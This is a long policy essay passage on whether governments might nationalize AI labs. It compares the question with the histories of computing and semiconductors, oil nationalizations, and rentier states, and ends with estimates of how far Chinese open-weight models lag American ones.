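Base models are the hardest case because they cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab spends $10 billion a year on research and training, and that running models for all the world's customers costs another $20 billion in total, however many labs share the work. A single lab could serve everyone for $30 billion a year, while five labs would spend $70 billion. An industry that one firm can supply for less than several firms could is a natural monopoly by the textbook definition.

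The AI industry doesn't behave like a monopoly yet. In 2026 at least five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) train models at or near the frontier, and several Chinese companies are not far behind. Prices have also dropped. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the cost of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips and methods account for much of that. A monopolist would have had them too, but would have had less reason to pass on the savings.

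The textbook definition assumes that every supplier sells the same thing, which is true of electricity because a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it. AI models differ and soon become obsolete, so duplicate research that looks wasteful also funds several different attempts at a better model. If competition speeds up progress even moderately, it could easily be worth the extra $40 billion in the example.

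AI could come to look more like electricity did in 1947 if training costs keep rising while improvement slows, because models would become more alike and investors would stop funding the weaker labs. Stanford's researchers put the computing cost of training GPT-4 in 2023 at roughly $80 million, and the most advanced models since then have probably cost much more. *The ownership of British industry in the post-war era* (Millward and Singleton, 1995) reports that the economist James Meade, advising the British government in the 1940s, listed market concentration, capital intensity and "senility" as grounds for nationalization. Frontier AI already needs enormous capital and is fairly concentrated, but it is a young industry that is still improving quickly.

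Even if only one lab survived, a government could follow the American example and leave it in private hands, while controlling its prices and requiring it to serve all customers. That would be harder than regulating a power company, because a regulator can check voltage far more easily than the quality of a model's answers. A lab with capped prices might save money by giving customers a slightly worse model. State ownership would weaken that incentive, but a state lab without competitors would also have less reason to improve its model.

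## Computing: military buyers and a private industry

Computers had obvious military uses from the start, and the US government paid for many of the first ones. In the 1940s, nobody knew how large the civilian market would be. Atomic energy was in much the same position, but Congress put it under government control and left computing to private companies. The government was the computer industry's biggest customer at first and later became one of many.

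### Who bought the first computers and chips

The Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, an electronic computer finished in 1945, because it needed artillery firing tables. IBM called its first large scientific machine, introduced in 1952, the Defense Calculator. A bigger order came for SAGE, an Air Force computer network built to combine radar reports and direct fighters toward Soviet bombers. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated in *Creating the Computer* (1988) that SAGE and a guidance computer for bombers brought IBM more than half of its American computing revenue in the 1950s. IBM later used what it had learned to build a reservation system with American Airlines.

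An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor invented it independently in 1958 and 1959, mostly with their companies' money. The Air Force had been funding a different approach, at Westinghouse, that the industry didn't adopt.

The government mattered more as a buyer. Early chips cost too much for almost anyone except the designers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft, who needed small, reliable computers. The economist John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971) lists American chip production in those years and the government's share of it, which includes the space program. Multiplying that share by total production gives the government's spending.

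| Year | Average price of a chip | Total production | Government share | Government spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million |
| 1963 | $31.60 | $16 million | 94% | $15 million |
| 1964 | $18.50 | $41 million | 85% | $35 million |
| 1965 | $8.33 | $79 million | 72% | $57 million |
| 1966 | $5.05 | $148 million | 53% | $78 million |
| 1967 | $3.32 | $228 million | 43% | $98 million |
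| 1968 | $2.33 | $312 million | 37% | $115 million |

The government's share fell even though it spent more every year, because civilian sales grew much faster. Military and space orders let manufacturers gain experience while chips were still expensive, and prices then fell far enough for ordinary businesses to buy them. Civilian demand would probably have appeared without these orders, but it would have taken longer.

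The government lost influence over chipmakers as its share of their sales shrank. By the late 1970s it bought only about a tenth of American semiconductors, and manufacturers designed their products for civilian customers. In 1980 the Pentagon started a program to develop very fast chips for weapons, partly because military electronics had fallen behind commercial ones. State ownership might have prevented this lag, since a state-owned manufacturer would have had to put military needs first. But that manufacturer might also have lost the civilian sales that paid for much of the industry's progress.

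### What the government used instead of ownership

The armed forces had an early chance to keep secret the transistor, the component from which engineers later built chips. In June 1948, Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, showed it to military officers about a week before announcing it to the public, and the officers did not classify it. Bell then taught other companies how to make transistors and licensed the patents for a fee.

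Military buyers had practical reasons to want a broad industry. They often required a second company to be able to make a component, so that one factory's failure wouldn't stop missile production. This practice, called second sourcing, forced companies to share designs with competitors. It also let the government replace a supplier that refused an order or charged too much, which removed one of the main reasons to own the supplier.

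Research grants supported work that companies had little reason to fund. From 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid universities to develop ways for many people to share one computer, and later to connect computers in a network that became the basis of the internet. The grants also helped build computer science departments at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Graduates of these departments could work anywhere, so the grants also helped train engineers for civilian employers such as banks and airlines.

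Export controls let the government restrict foreign buyers without taking over the sellers. The United States and its allies coordinated their limits on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1977 the Carter administration stopped the American company Control Data from selling the Soviet Union a powerful computer for weather forecasting, because the buyer could have used it for military calculations. Controls could also encourage competitors. After the US government blocked the sale of a Control Data supercomputer to France's nuclear program in the 1960s, the French government started a national plan to build its own computer industry.

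The government did own some facilities for especially secret work. Around 1990 the National Security Agency, which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, opened a chip plant at its headquarters and hired National Semiconductor to run it. Contractors had also supplied the expertise at the government-owned atomic plants, but here the state owned only the plant that made its secret chips and left the rest of the industry in private hands.

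### The decree that opened Bell's patents

AT&T controlled most of the American telephone system, along with Bell Labs and the equipment maker Western Electric. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department objected because Western Electric made missiles and managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. This military work helped protect AT&T from a breakup.

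The 1956 settlement kept AT&T intact. In return, the company had to license its roughly 7,800 existing patents without royalties, and later patents for a reasonable fee. It also had to stay out of most businesses other than communications, although it could keep working for the government. Many of the patents had uses outside telephones, partly because Bell Labs had done so much military research during the Second World War.

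*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect by comparing how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents owned by others. In the first five years after the decree, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. There was no increase in telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the market and newcomers had few customers for a good invention.

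Patent citations are an imperfect measure, since a cited patent may have contributed little to the later invention. Bell had also been licensing the transistor for several years before the decree, so the decree didn't create the semiconductor industry. But the comparison is good evidence that opening a dominant company's technology can increase innovation where others are free to compete, and the government got this result without buying AT&T.

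### Why Soviet computing fell behind

The Soviet computer industry had early successes under state ownership. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a working electronic computer by 1951, and Soviet engineers built capable machines for missile defense and space flight. The country had much more trouble producing reliable computers in large numbers and getting factories and offices to use them.

Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union was right to copy IBM's System/360 computers, starting in the late 1960s. Critics, including some former Soviet engineers, say the country discarded good domestic designs and tied itself to machines already several years old. Defenders reply that Soviet computers had been incompatible with each other, and that copying IBM gave users one standard and a large supply of existing software.

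Other explanations involve incentives. A factory could meet its production target by delivering machines, even if they came with poor software and nobody repaired them. Managers of other factories had little reason to install computers that might reveal how much they could really produce. Military institutes kept their best work secret from civilian ones, and CoCom made it harder to buy replacements abroad.

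In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), Benjamin Peters blames rivalry within the state for the failure of a proposed national computer network in the Soviet Union. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov wanted to connect factories and planning offices across the country. The state owned the industry but did not have it under one coherent command, and ministries fought over who would control the network and its budget.

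In an interview in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding cites a 1969 CIA report which found that the Soviet Union lacked quick ways to spread advances. He thinks central planning was much better suited to specific missions, such as launching Sputnik, the first satellite, than to computerization. Ding also says the resulting stagnation ultimately led to the country's collapse, which overstates its role because the Soviet Union also had severe problems with agriculture, military spending and ethnic conflict.

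The lag eventually worried the Soviet military too. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that small children in America played with computers, while not every office in his defense ministry had one. He feared that a country without a modern civilian economy couldn't build modern weapons.

State ownership alone does not necessarily hold computing back. In the 1980s France's state telephone service gave households free terminals for Minitel, an online service with directories, shopping and messages, and millions of people used it years before most households elsewhere went online. The internet later replaced it. Minitel may have done better than Soviet computing because private companies could sell services through it and keep much of the revenue, whereas Soviet planners tried to direct both the industry and its customers.

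### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding built a general theory of national power partly on the history of computing. He developed it in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), and a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, even if someone else invented it. The usual view, which he calls the leading-sector theory, is that a country rises by dominating invention in a new, fast-growing industry and collecting monopoly profits from it.

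Ding and Dafoe note that economists largely agree on three features of a general-purpose technology. It keeps improving, it has uses in most industries, and it becomes more valuable as people invent other things to go with it. The third feature makes adoption slow, because each industry first has to change its equipment and methods.

Ding thinks the speed of adoption depends largely on how many people have ordinary engineering skills. A few brilliant scientists can invent a computer, but thousands of companies then need someone who can program it for their own payrolls, warehouses or machine tools. Countries train these people in different ways, and a new technology often requires a new discipline, as computers did. Ding tests the theory on three periods:

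| Period | Famous new industry | What Ding thinks mattered more | Source of broad skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Cotton textiles in Britain | Spread of iron machinery in Britain | Mechanics' institutes with evening lectures |
| Second, about 1870 to 1914 | Chemicals in Germany | Interchangeable parts and machine tools in the United States | Mechanical engineering at public universities |
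| Third, late 20th century | Consumer electronics and chips in Japan | Spread of computers in the United States | Computer science degrees and immigration |

Britain is the least useful test. It led in both cotton and machinery, so Ding has to rely on details such as when productivity rose. Germany and Japan are better tests, because each led in an important new industry without becoming the leading economy. But three cases can't rule out other causes. The United States also had abundant natural resources and a much larger home market than Germany. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book doesn't fully explain why Britain became a great power. He assumes that technology mattered most and examines how it helped Britain.

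In his book, Ding also tests the theory statistically in a larger group of countries, using data on software engineering training and the spread of computers. The theory predicts that countries with broader training will computerize more. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, reviewing the book in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), thinks its statistical and historical evidence together make a persuasive case that others have paid too much attention to leading sectors. The test extends the theory beyond a few great powers, but it covers only one technology. It also can't easily establish whether training came before computerization, since a country that buys many computers will want to train more programmers.

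Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who contributed to the same collection, object that Ding doesn't specify in advance which institutions spread technology well. If he identifies good institutions only after a country has succeeded, the theory can't be proven wrong. Ding concedes that he has no exact recipe, but replies that successful institutions have always given many people the relevant engineering skills. This partly answers the objection, because a researcher can count trained engineers before knowing which country will succeed.

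Drezner adds that the theory is of little help to governments if they can't tell which new technology will be general-purpose. Ding points to a method that counts how many fields of technology mention an invention in their patents. AI is an easier case than most, since people already use it in many industries.

Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics, and Ding largely agrees. He suggests that helping a technology spread brings small benefits to many people, while helping a leading industry brings large benefits to a few companies. Those companies have more reason to lobby, so a government might favor AI labs even if better training for ordinary engineers would do more for the country.

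### The rivalry with Japan

In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan would use its lead in electronics and semiconductors to become the world's dominant economy (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). In one poll late in the decade, more Americans saw Japan as a threat to national security than saw the Soviet Union as one. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned that Japan would eventually turn its economic strength into military power.

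Washington responded without nationalizing its chipmakers. In 1986 Japan agreed to open its market to foreign chips and stop selling its own below cost. American officials opposed Fujitsu's attempt to buy Fairchild, and the Japanese company withdrew in 1987. That year 14 American companies formed Sematech, a research group to improve chip manufacturing, and the Pentagon agreed to contribute about $100 million a year. American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s. Sematech probably deserves only part of the credit, because Intel's processors were selling very well and South Korean companies were taking memory chip sales from Japan.

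Ding says in ChinaTalk that Japan reached about 90 percent of American productivity and then stalled in the 1990s. Japanese companies made excellent electronics, but the rest of the economy adopted computers more slowly than America's did. Japan had strong computing centers at some universities but too few places that trained ordinary software engineers. American universities could change their courses more easily, and the United States also attracted many foreign engineers.

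In the collection by Drezner and colleagues, the political scientist David Kang offers a simpler explanation. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed twice the American income per person to have an economy of the same size. Kang also thinks Japan's failure to make economic reforms explains its stagnation better than slow adoption of technology does. Ding has acknowledged that fiscal and monetary policy contributed. Slow computerization may well have hurt Japan, but a banking crisis and poor economic policy can also stop a country's growth, so the case can't show how much computers mattered.

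Ding responds to the point about population by arguing that power depends on both the size of an economy and its efficiency. He writes that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent. These figures are inconsistent, because Japan had half of America's population, so 85 percent per person would give it only about 43 percent of America's total output. The 71 percent figure appears to use market exchange rates, which were very favorable to the yen, while the 85 percent figure adjusts for differences in prices.

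Ding claims that China, at about 65 percent of American output, has further to go than Japan did at its peak, but that figure uses market exchange rates. Adjusted for price differences between the countries, China's economy is already larger than America's. China is still far behind in output per person, but Kang seems right that its size makes it a more serious economic rival than Japan was.

### What diffusion would mean for AI labs

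If Ding's theory applies to AI, owning a frontier lab would do little for national power, just as owning power stations did little for factory design. Ding recommends training more ordinary AI engineers, including at community colleges, and giving universities and smaller companies access to computing power. He thinks American officials worry too much about keeping advanced inventions from China, and that turning away Chinese students would reduce the supply of engineers America needs.

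The theory does support some forms of state control. If one lab gained a monopoly and charged so much that few businesses could use its models, the government might require it to license them, as the 1956 decree required AT&T to license its patents. This would be riskier for AI, because AT&T could fund research with its telephone revenue, whereas a lab that had to give away its main product might have trouble funding the next one. A government could reduce this risk by applying the rule only to older models. The decree's failure to increase innovation in telecommunications suggests that access to a model wouldn't help competitors much if the lab could keep them from reaching customers.

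All of this assumes that AI's benefits will arrive slowly and through many users. In Wang's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025), Ding says AI adoption is still early and that previous general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity across an economy. He told The GW Hatchet, a student newspaper, not to expect significant gains before 2030. Computers followed this pattern. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity boomed in the following decade.

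AGI could be an exception to this pattern if it supplied the skills that Ding thinks limit adoption. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly. If AGI can supply those skills, a country with few engineers could still adopt it quickly, and access to the best models and enough chips would matter more than education. A government would then have more reason to control the labs.

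The theory also applies less well to military uses that need only a few users, such as cyber attacks. The designers of Minuteman II didn't have to wait for American offices to computerize before putting chips in a missile. Computing's history suggests that a government can buy such a capability from private companies, but the US government had several chip suppliers to choose from, and the chips weren't weapons by themselves.

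## Oil: nationalization to capture income

Oil is the best historical test of whether economic value alone can lead a state to take over companies, because governments have seized many oil companies without any military plan for them. They wanted the rent, the large gap between what oil from a good field sells for and what it costs to produce. In the mid-1970s, a barrel of Saudi oil cost well under a dollar to pump and sold for more than $10.

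### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon offered an explanation he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company invests, it can choose between countries and has money and skills the host country lacks, so the government must offer good terms. Once the company has drilled its wells and laid its pipelines, it can't move them.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a field that will earn $200 million a year after running costs. It would not invest if it expected a 90 percent tax, because the remaining $20 million a year would take 50 years to repay the cost. But once it has spent the money, it would rather keep $20 million a year than walk away. Local engineers also learn the business over time, so the government needs the company less.

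The theory works less well outside mining and oil. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews studies which found that manufacturers, especially those with advanced technology, usually kept their bargaining power. Foreign carmakers in Mexico even gained power after they arrived, partly because the government wanted the new technology they promised. Political allies help too. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

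### Mexico in 1938

On 18 March 1938, Mexican President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated 17 American, Dutch and British oil companies, according to *Diplomacy of expropriation* (Jayne, 1998). Mexican Eagle, a subsidiary of Royal Dutch Shell, produced over 60 percent of the country's oil, and American companies produced about 30 percent. The U.S. State Department's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938* describes strong popular resentment of the companies, which sent most of their profits abroad and often paid Mexicans half as much as other employees in the same jobs.

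*The Empire Struck Back* (Maurer 2011) shows that most of the oil industry Mexico seized was in poor shape, which makes the seizure a doubtful example of a state taking a rich industry for its income. Production fell every year from 1921 to 1933 as salt water flooded the fields, and the main American producer steadily lost money in the 1930s. Only the Poza Rica fields, which Mexican Eagle controlled, looked promising.

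The government wasn't placing a heavier burden on producers either. Maurer estimates that the burden on crude producers fell after 1922. Oil taxes rose from 15 percent of the value of crude production in 1925 to more than 30 percent by 1931, but most of that money came from gasoline taxes and import duties. The government got its best terms at Poza Rica, where Mexican Eagle agreed in 1937 to hand over 35 percent of the oil from federal land.

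A labor dispute triggered the seizure. The oil workers' union demanded a large raise, and a government commission decided that the companies could afford $7.3 million a year. The companies reported total profits of only $3.7 million for 1936, but the government accused them of hiding profits by selling oil cheaply to their own affiliates, and put the true figure at $15.4 million. The companies defied a Supreme Court ruling in the workers' favor. Workers began seizing loading terminals and shutting pipelines, and Cárdenas nationalized the industry within days. Maurer thinks the American companies took this risk because their fields were worth little and they wanted to discourage unions in countries such as Venezuela.

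The companies organized a boycott, Mexican exports fell by half, and Nazi Germany became the main customer. Excluding gasoline taxes, the government's real income from oil exceeded its earlier level in only one of the next eight years. In 1944, oil workers' real pay was about the same as in 1937.

Mexico also paid a high price. *The Empire Struck Back* calculates that the payments to Mexican Eagle were worth $43.6 million in 1938 money, while the stock market had valued the whole company at $12.2 million in 1936. Fear of expropriation may have already lowered that market value, since the 1917 constitution had declared oil in the ground to be national property. But the payments also far exceeded the $16.5 million book value of the company's assets.

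Mexico's case shows that a dispute over income can lead to nationalization without a military motive. But it is poor evidence that nationalization raises income, at least when the oil fields are declining and foreign buyers can buy elsewhere.

### The takeovers of the 1970s

The governments that took over oil companies in the 1970s had much better fields, and most were already taking a large share of the profits.

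| Country | Foreign owners | State's share of profits before takeover | Takeover | Oil output, barrels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | British, Dutch, French and American consortium | At least half since 1952 | Main company seized in 1972 | 1.5 million in 1972, 3.5 million in 1979 |
| Saudi Arabia | Four American companies | At least half since 1950 | Bought in stages, 1973 to 1980 | 3.8 million in 1970, 9.9 million in 1980 |
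| Venezuela | Mainly Exxon, Shell and Gulf | Well over 80 percent by 1974 | Whole industry bought in 1976 | 3.7 million in 1970, 2.3 million in 1976 |

The immediate cause of nationalization in Iraq was the consortium's decision to cut output from its largest field during a long dispute. Saudi Arabia negotiated a buyout of the American companies and kept them on to help run the fields and sell the oil. In Venezuela, concessions were due to start expiring in 1983, so the companies had already cut investment, and output fell well before the state took over. Libya seized BP's holdings in 1971 to punish Britain for letting Iran occupy three islands in the Persian Gulf, and income had little to do with it.

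Higher prices caused most of the huge rise in these governments' revenue. Between October 1973 and January 1974, the official price of Saudi crude rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. With a 12.5 percent royalty and a 55 percent tax on profits, a government's income rose from about $1.80 a barrel to about $7, even if it owned none of the oil. Ownership let the state capture the rest of the rent. It also let the government decide how much to pump, which a tax on profits wouldn't have done. That control mattered a great deal to countries trying to keep prices high.

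### When governments nationalize oil

In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin tested whether high prices make nationalization more likely. In an earlier VoxEU summary, they counted 73 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Most happened in the 1970s, when prices were high, and there were almost none in the 1980s and 1990s. The published article extends the period to 2006.

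Governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was high relative to its long-term trend and political institutions were weak. The two measures of institutions were how democratic a country was and how far other institutions could restrain its leader. The result held in comparisons of each country only with itself in other years, which rules out explanations based on lasting differences between countries, such as geography.

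Private companies usually produce oil more efficiently than governments do, so it is puzzling that governments seize oil fields instead of just raising taxes. Guriev and colleagues built a model to explain this. As an invented example, suppose a field earns $100 million in a normal year, of which the government takes $70 million. If the government seizes the field, it gains the company's $30 million this year, but the field earns only $60 million a year after that, $10 million less than the government used to take. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those later losses are worth $100 million today, which is more than the $30 million gain, so seizure doesn't pay. But if the oil price quadruples for a year, the company's share of that year's income is $120 million, and seizure does pay.

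A tax that rose with the oil price could remove this temptation, because the government would get most of the windfall while the company kept running the field. But the government both signs the contract and enforces it, so the company can't rely on a promise that it will keep some of the windfall. If it expects to lose every windfall, it has little reason to look for new oil. Strong courts and legislatures make such promises more credible, which would explain why institutions matter.

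The evidence that high prices lead to nationalization is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because every country faces roughly the same world price in a given year. The study therefore can't easily separate the effect of prices from other worldwide changes in the 1970s, such as decolonization and governments copying one another. Nationalization returned when prices rose again in the 2000s, which strengthens the case for a price effect because many of those other conditions had changed. In 2007 ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon large investments in Venezuela. Russia gained control of Shell's Sakhalin-2 project without an expropriation law. A state environmental agency threatened to withdraw the project's license, and Shell then sold a controlling stake to the state gas company.

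### Britain and Anglo-Persian

Britain had a military reason to buy a stake in an oil company. The Royal Navy was switching from coal, which Britain had plenty of, to oil, which it mostly had to import. In 1914 the government paid about £2.2 million for 51 percent of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which produced oil in Iran. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, also negotiated a long-term supply of fuel oil. The government appointed two directors who could veto decisions affecting naval or foreign policy, but it promised to leave commercial decisions to the company.

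A supply contract alone might not have been enough, because Anglo-Persian was short of money and officials feared that Shell would take it over. The government bought shares, which provided the capital and prevented a takeover. Even so, a military motive led to less state control here than an economic motive did in Mexico, because the navy needed reliable fuel and had no reason to run oil fields.

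Iran's interest in the same company was income. In 1950 the company, by then called Anglo-Iranian, paid more in tax to Britain than in royalties to Iran. Iran nationalized it the following year. The British technicians left and Britain organized a boycott. Without tankers and foreign buyers, Iran could sell little oil, and by 1952 its production had fallen by more than 90 percent. Britain and the United States helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953, and foreign companies returned to run the fields, although Iran kept formal ownership.

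### What a state could seize from an AI company

*Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) argues that oil is a better comparison for AI and chips than nuclear technology is, citing the dominance of private companies, competition between states and fragile supply chains. These similarities are real, but an oil company is easy to seize for a different reason, which is that its fields stay where they are and can produce for decades after the owners leave. By contrast, some of an AI company's assets would survive a takeover much better than others.

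Data centers are the closest match. A company can't move the building or its power connection. However, much of the cost is in chips, and the big cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years. A foreign government that seized an American data center would need replacement chips, and the United States could block their export. Eden and colleagues expect a company to keep its bargaining power when the host government depends on a continuing supply of new technology, as it would here.

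An AI company's staff can leave. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. A government might pay people to stay or appeal to their patriotism, but it would have trouble forcing researchers to have good ideas.

A model's parameters are easy to copy, which makes them easier to take than an oil field but less valuable to the state that takes them. If Mexico takes an oil field from Shell, Shell no longer has it, but a lab whose model is copied can keep selling access to the original unless its own government stops it. A foreign state that seized a data center might also find that the company had encrypted the model or erased it remotely.

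Revenue would be the hardest thing for a government to keep after nationalizing an AI lab, because a model loses value as soon as competitors release better ones. Suppose a lab earns $30 billion a year after running costs and spends $20 billion of it on research. A government could triple the lab's profit by stopping the research, but only until customers switched to newer models. To preserve the income, the government would have to retain the researchers and keep paying for their work, so it would gain much less than the lab's revenue.

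Two developments could make AI labs more like oil fields. If progress stalled, old models would keep their value and the state could manage with fewer researchers. If AI systems could do the research, a state that held the models and the chips might not need the staff at all. AGI would therefore make it easier for a state to profit from seizing a lab, and would also make the lab's income more tempting.

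### Host states and home states

Guriev and colleagues studied foreign-owned companies, like those taken over in Mexico, in Iran and in most of the 1970s nationalizations. These companies sent their profits abroad, and their owners couldn't vote in the host country. The United States, by contrast, is home to most of the leading AI labs and can already tax them. When oil prices soared again at the end of the 1970s, Congress left American oil companies private and passed a windfall profit tax in 1980.

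Foreign AI is harder for a country to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a future Britain whose automated businesses pay license fees to foreign AI companies. If a British business earns £100 million before its license fee and pays £90 million to an American lab, Britain's corporate tax applies only to the remaining £10 million, and competition may reduce that to almost nothing. A tax on robots would miss the fee too. The study recommends taxing AI revenue directly or taxing payments as they leave the country. Another option is to encourage competition between AI suppliers, which would lower the fees but leave less income to tax.

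Such a country might have a strong motive to nationalize AI, but it would have very little to seize. If the models, chips and staff are in the United States, seizing an AI lab's London office won't bring in the license fees. The United States could seize the whole company, but it has less need to because it can tax the profits.

Domestic taxes can also miss some of the income. Technology companies have often moved patents and profits to low-tax countries, and a lab that spends everything on growth may report no profit while its shares become very valuable. Public shareholdings, which American politicians and OpenAI have discussed in 2026, would capture some of that gain without requiring the state to run the company.

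### States that live on AI income

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* that a state living mainly on AI income might stop caring whether its citizens were productive. They compare it to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their people's work. A government that depends on income taxes has a reason to build schools and roads, because healthier and better-educated people pay more tax. If AI did the work, money spent on people would bring no such return. Citizens would also lose bargaining power, since they could no longer threaten to stop working. Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil, because it won't run out and could replace the soldiers and officials rulers depend on.

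*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about tax revenue. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments tax tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But the state would then depend on AI revenue, which is what weakens that incentive. The tax could pay for schools and pensions without giving the government an economic reason to provide them.

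Oil states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite research comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014 and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea still had 109 infant deaths per thousand births in 2010. The researchers attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced, since a ruler who fears revolt has a reason to buy support. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolts much less threatening.

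One reply to their argument is that the resource curse may not exist. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, used data from 1800 to 2006 to follow countries over time, instead of comparing rich and poor countries at one time, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. The political scientists Andersen and Ross object that the effect may have changed over those two centuries. They argue that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments captured rents that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the nationalizations helped create the curse.

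The evidence for the curse is also stronger for dictatorships than for democracies. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. This doesn't mean that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. It now taxes oil profits at 78 percent and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund. Drago and Laine accept Norway as an exception but doubt that many countries could copy it.

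The United States already has elections and courts, so Norway is a more relevant precedent than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and oil provides only about 30 percent of state revenue. No democracy has had to survive while its government needed almost nobody's labor. Replacing private AI companies with a state monopoly wouldn't restore the need for workers, and it would put the income under the direct control of whoever ran the government.

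## China's open-weight models: whether an AI lead can be kept from rivals

A state that seizes an AI lab can keep the benefits from rivals, as it could with an oil field, only if those rivals can't soon build or download an equally good model. Chinese companies have made this a practical problem by publishing the trained parameters of many of their best models, which anyone with enough hardware can run. These open-weight models trail the best American ones by months rather than years.

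### When a lead is worth seizing

Seizing a lab to preserve a national lead in AI makes sense only if the government can keep rivals from catching up and must own the lab to do so. If rivals will catch up regardless, the government gains more by helping domestic companies adopt AI quickly. If export controls and security rules can protect the lead, the government doesn't need to own the lab.

A government takeover might shorten an AI lab's lead, depending on how its rivals catch up. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead, and a takeover delays it by four months because some researchers quit and the rest have to move to a secure site. If its rivals make their own discoveries, they keep working and the lead falls to two months. If they can only copy, the delay also holds them back, because they have to wait for the lab's next model. Better secrecy might then extend the lead to nine months.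 A takeover therefore makes most sense against rivals who depend on copying.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to assume that Chinese labs can make progress without copying. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Amodei meant a deliberate slowdown for safety, but the same limit would apply to a disruptive takeover. Chinese progress can also be an argument against much milder controls. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the White House adviser David Sacks said in July 2026 that it showed the United States couldn't risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation.

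### How long American leads last

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the delay between a closed American model and an equally capable open one is a rough measure of how long an American lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the delay for general ability by combining many tests into one score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking, as does a newer study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* includes the Chinese company DeepSeek's own estimate of the delay.

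| Estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available, January to May | 4 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | General | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, in The Decoder, May 2026 | Five subjects, including coding and science | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
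| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a lenient rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

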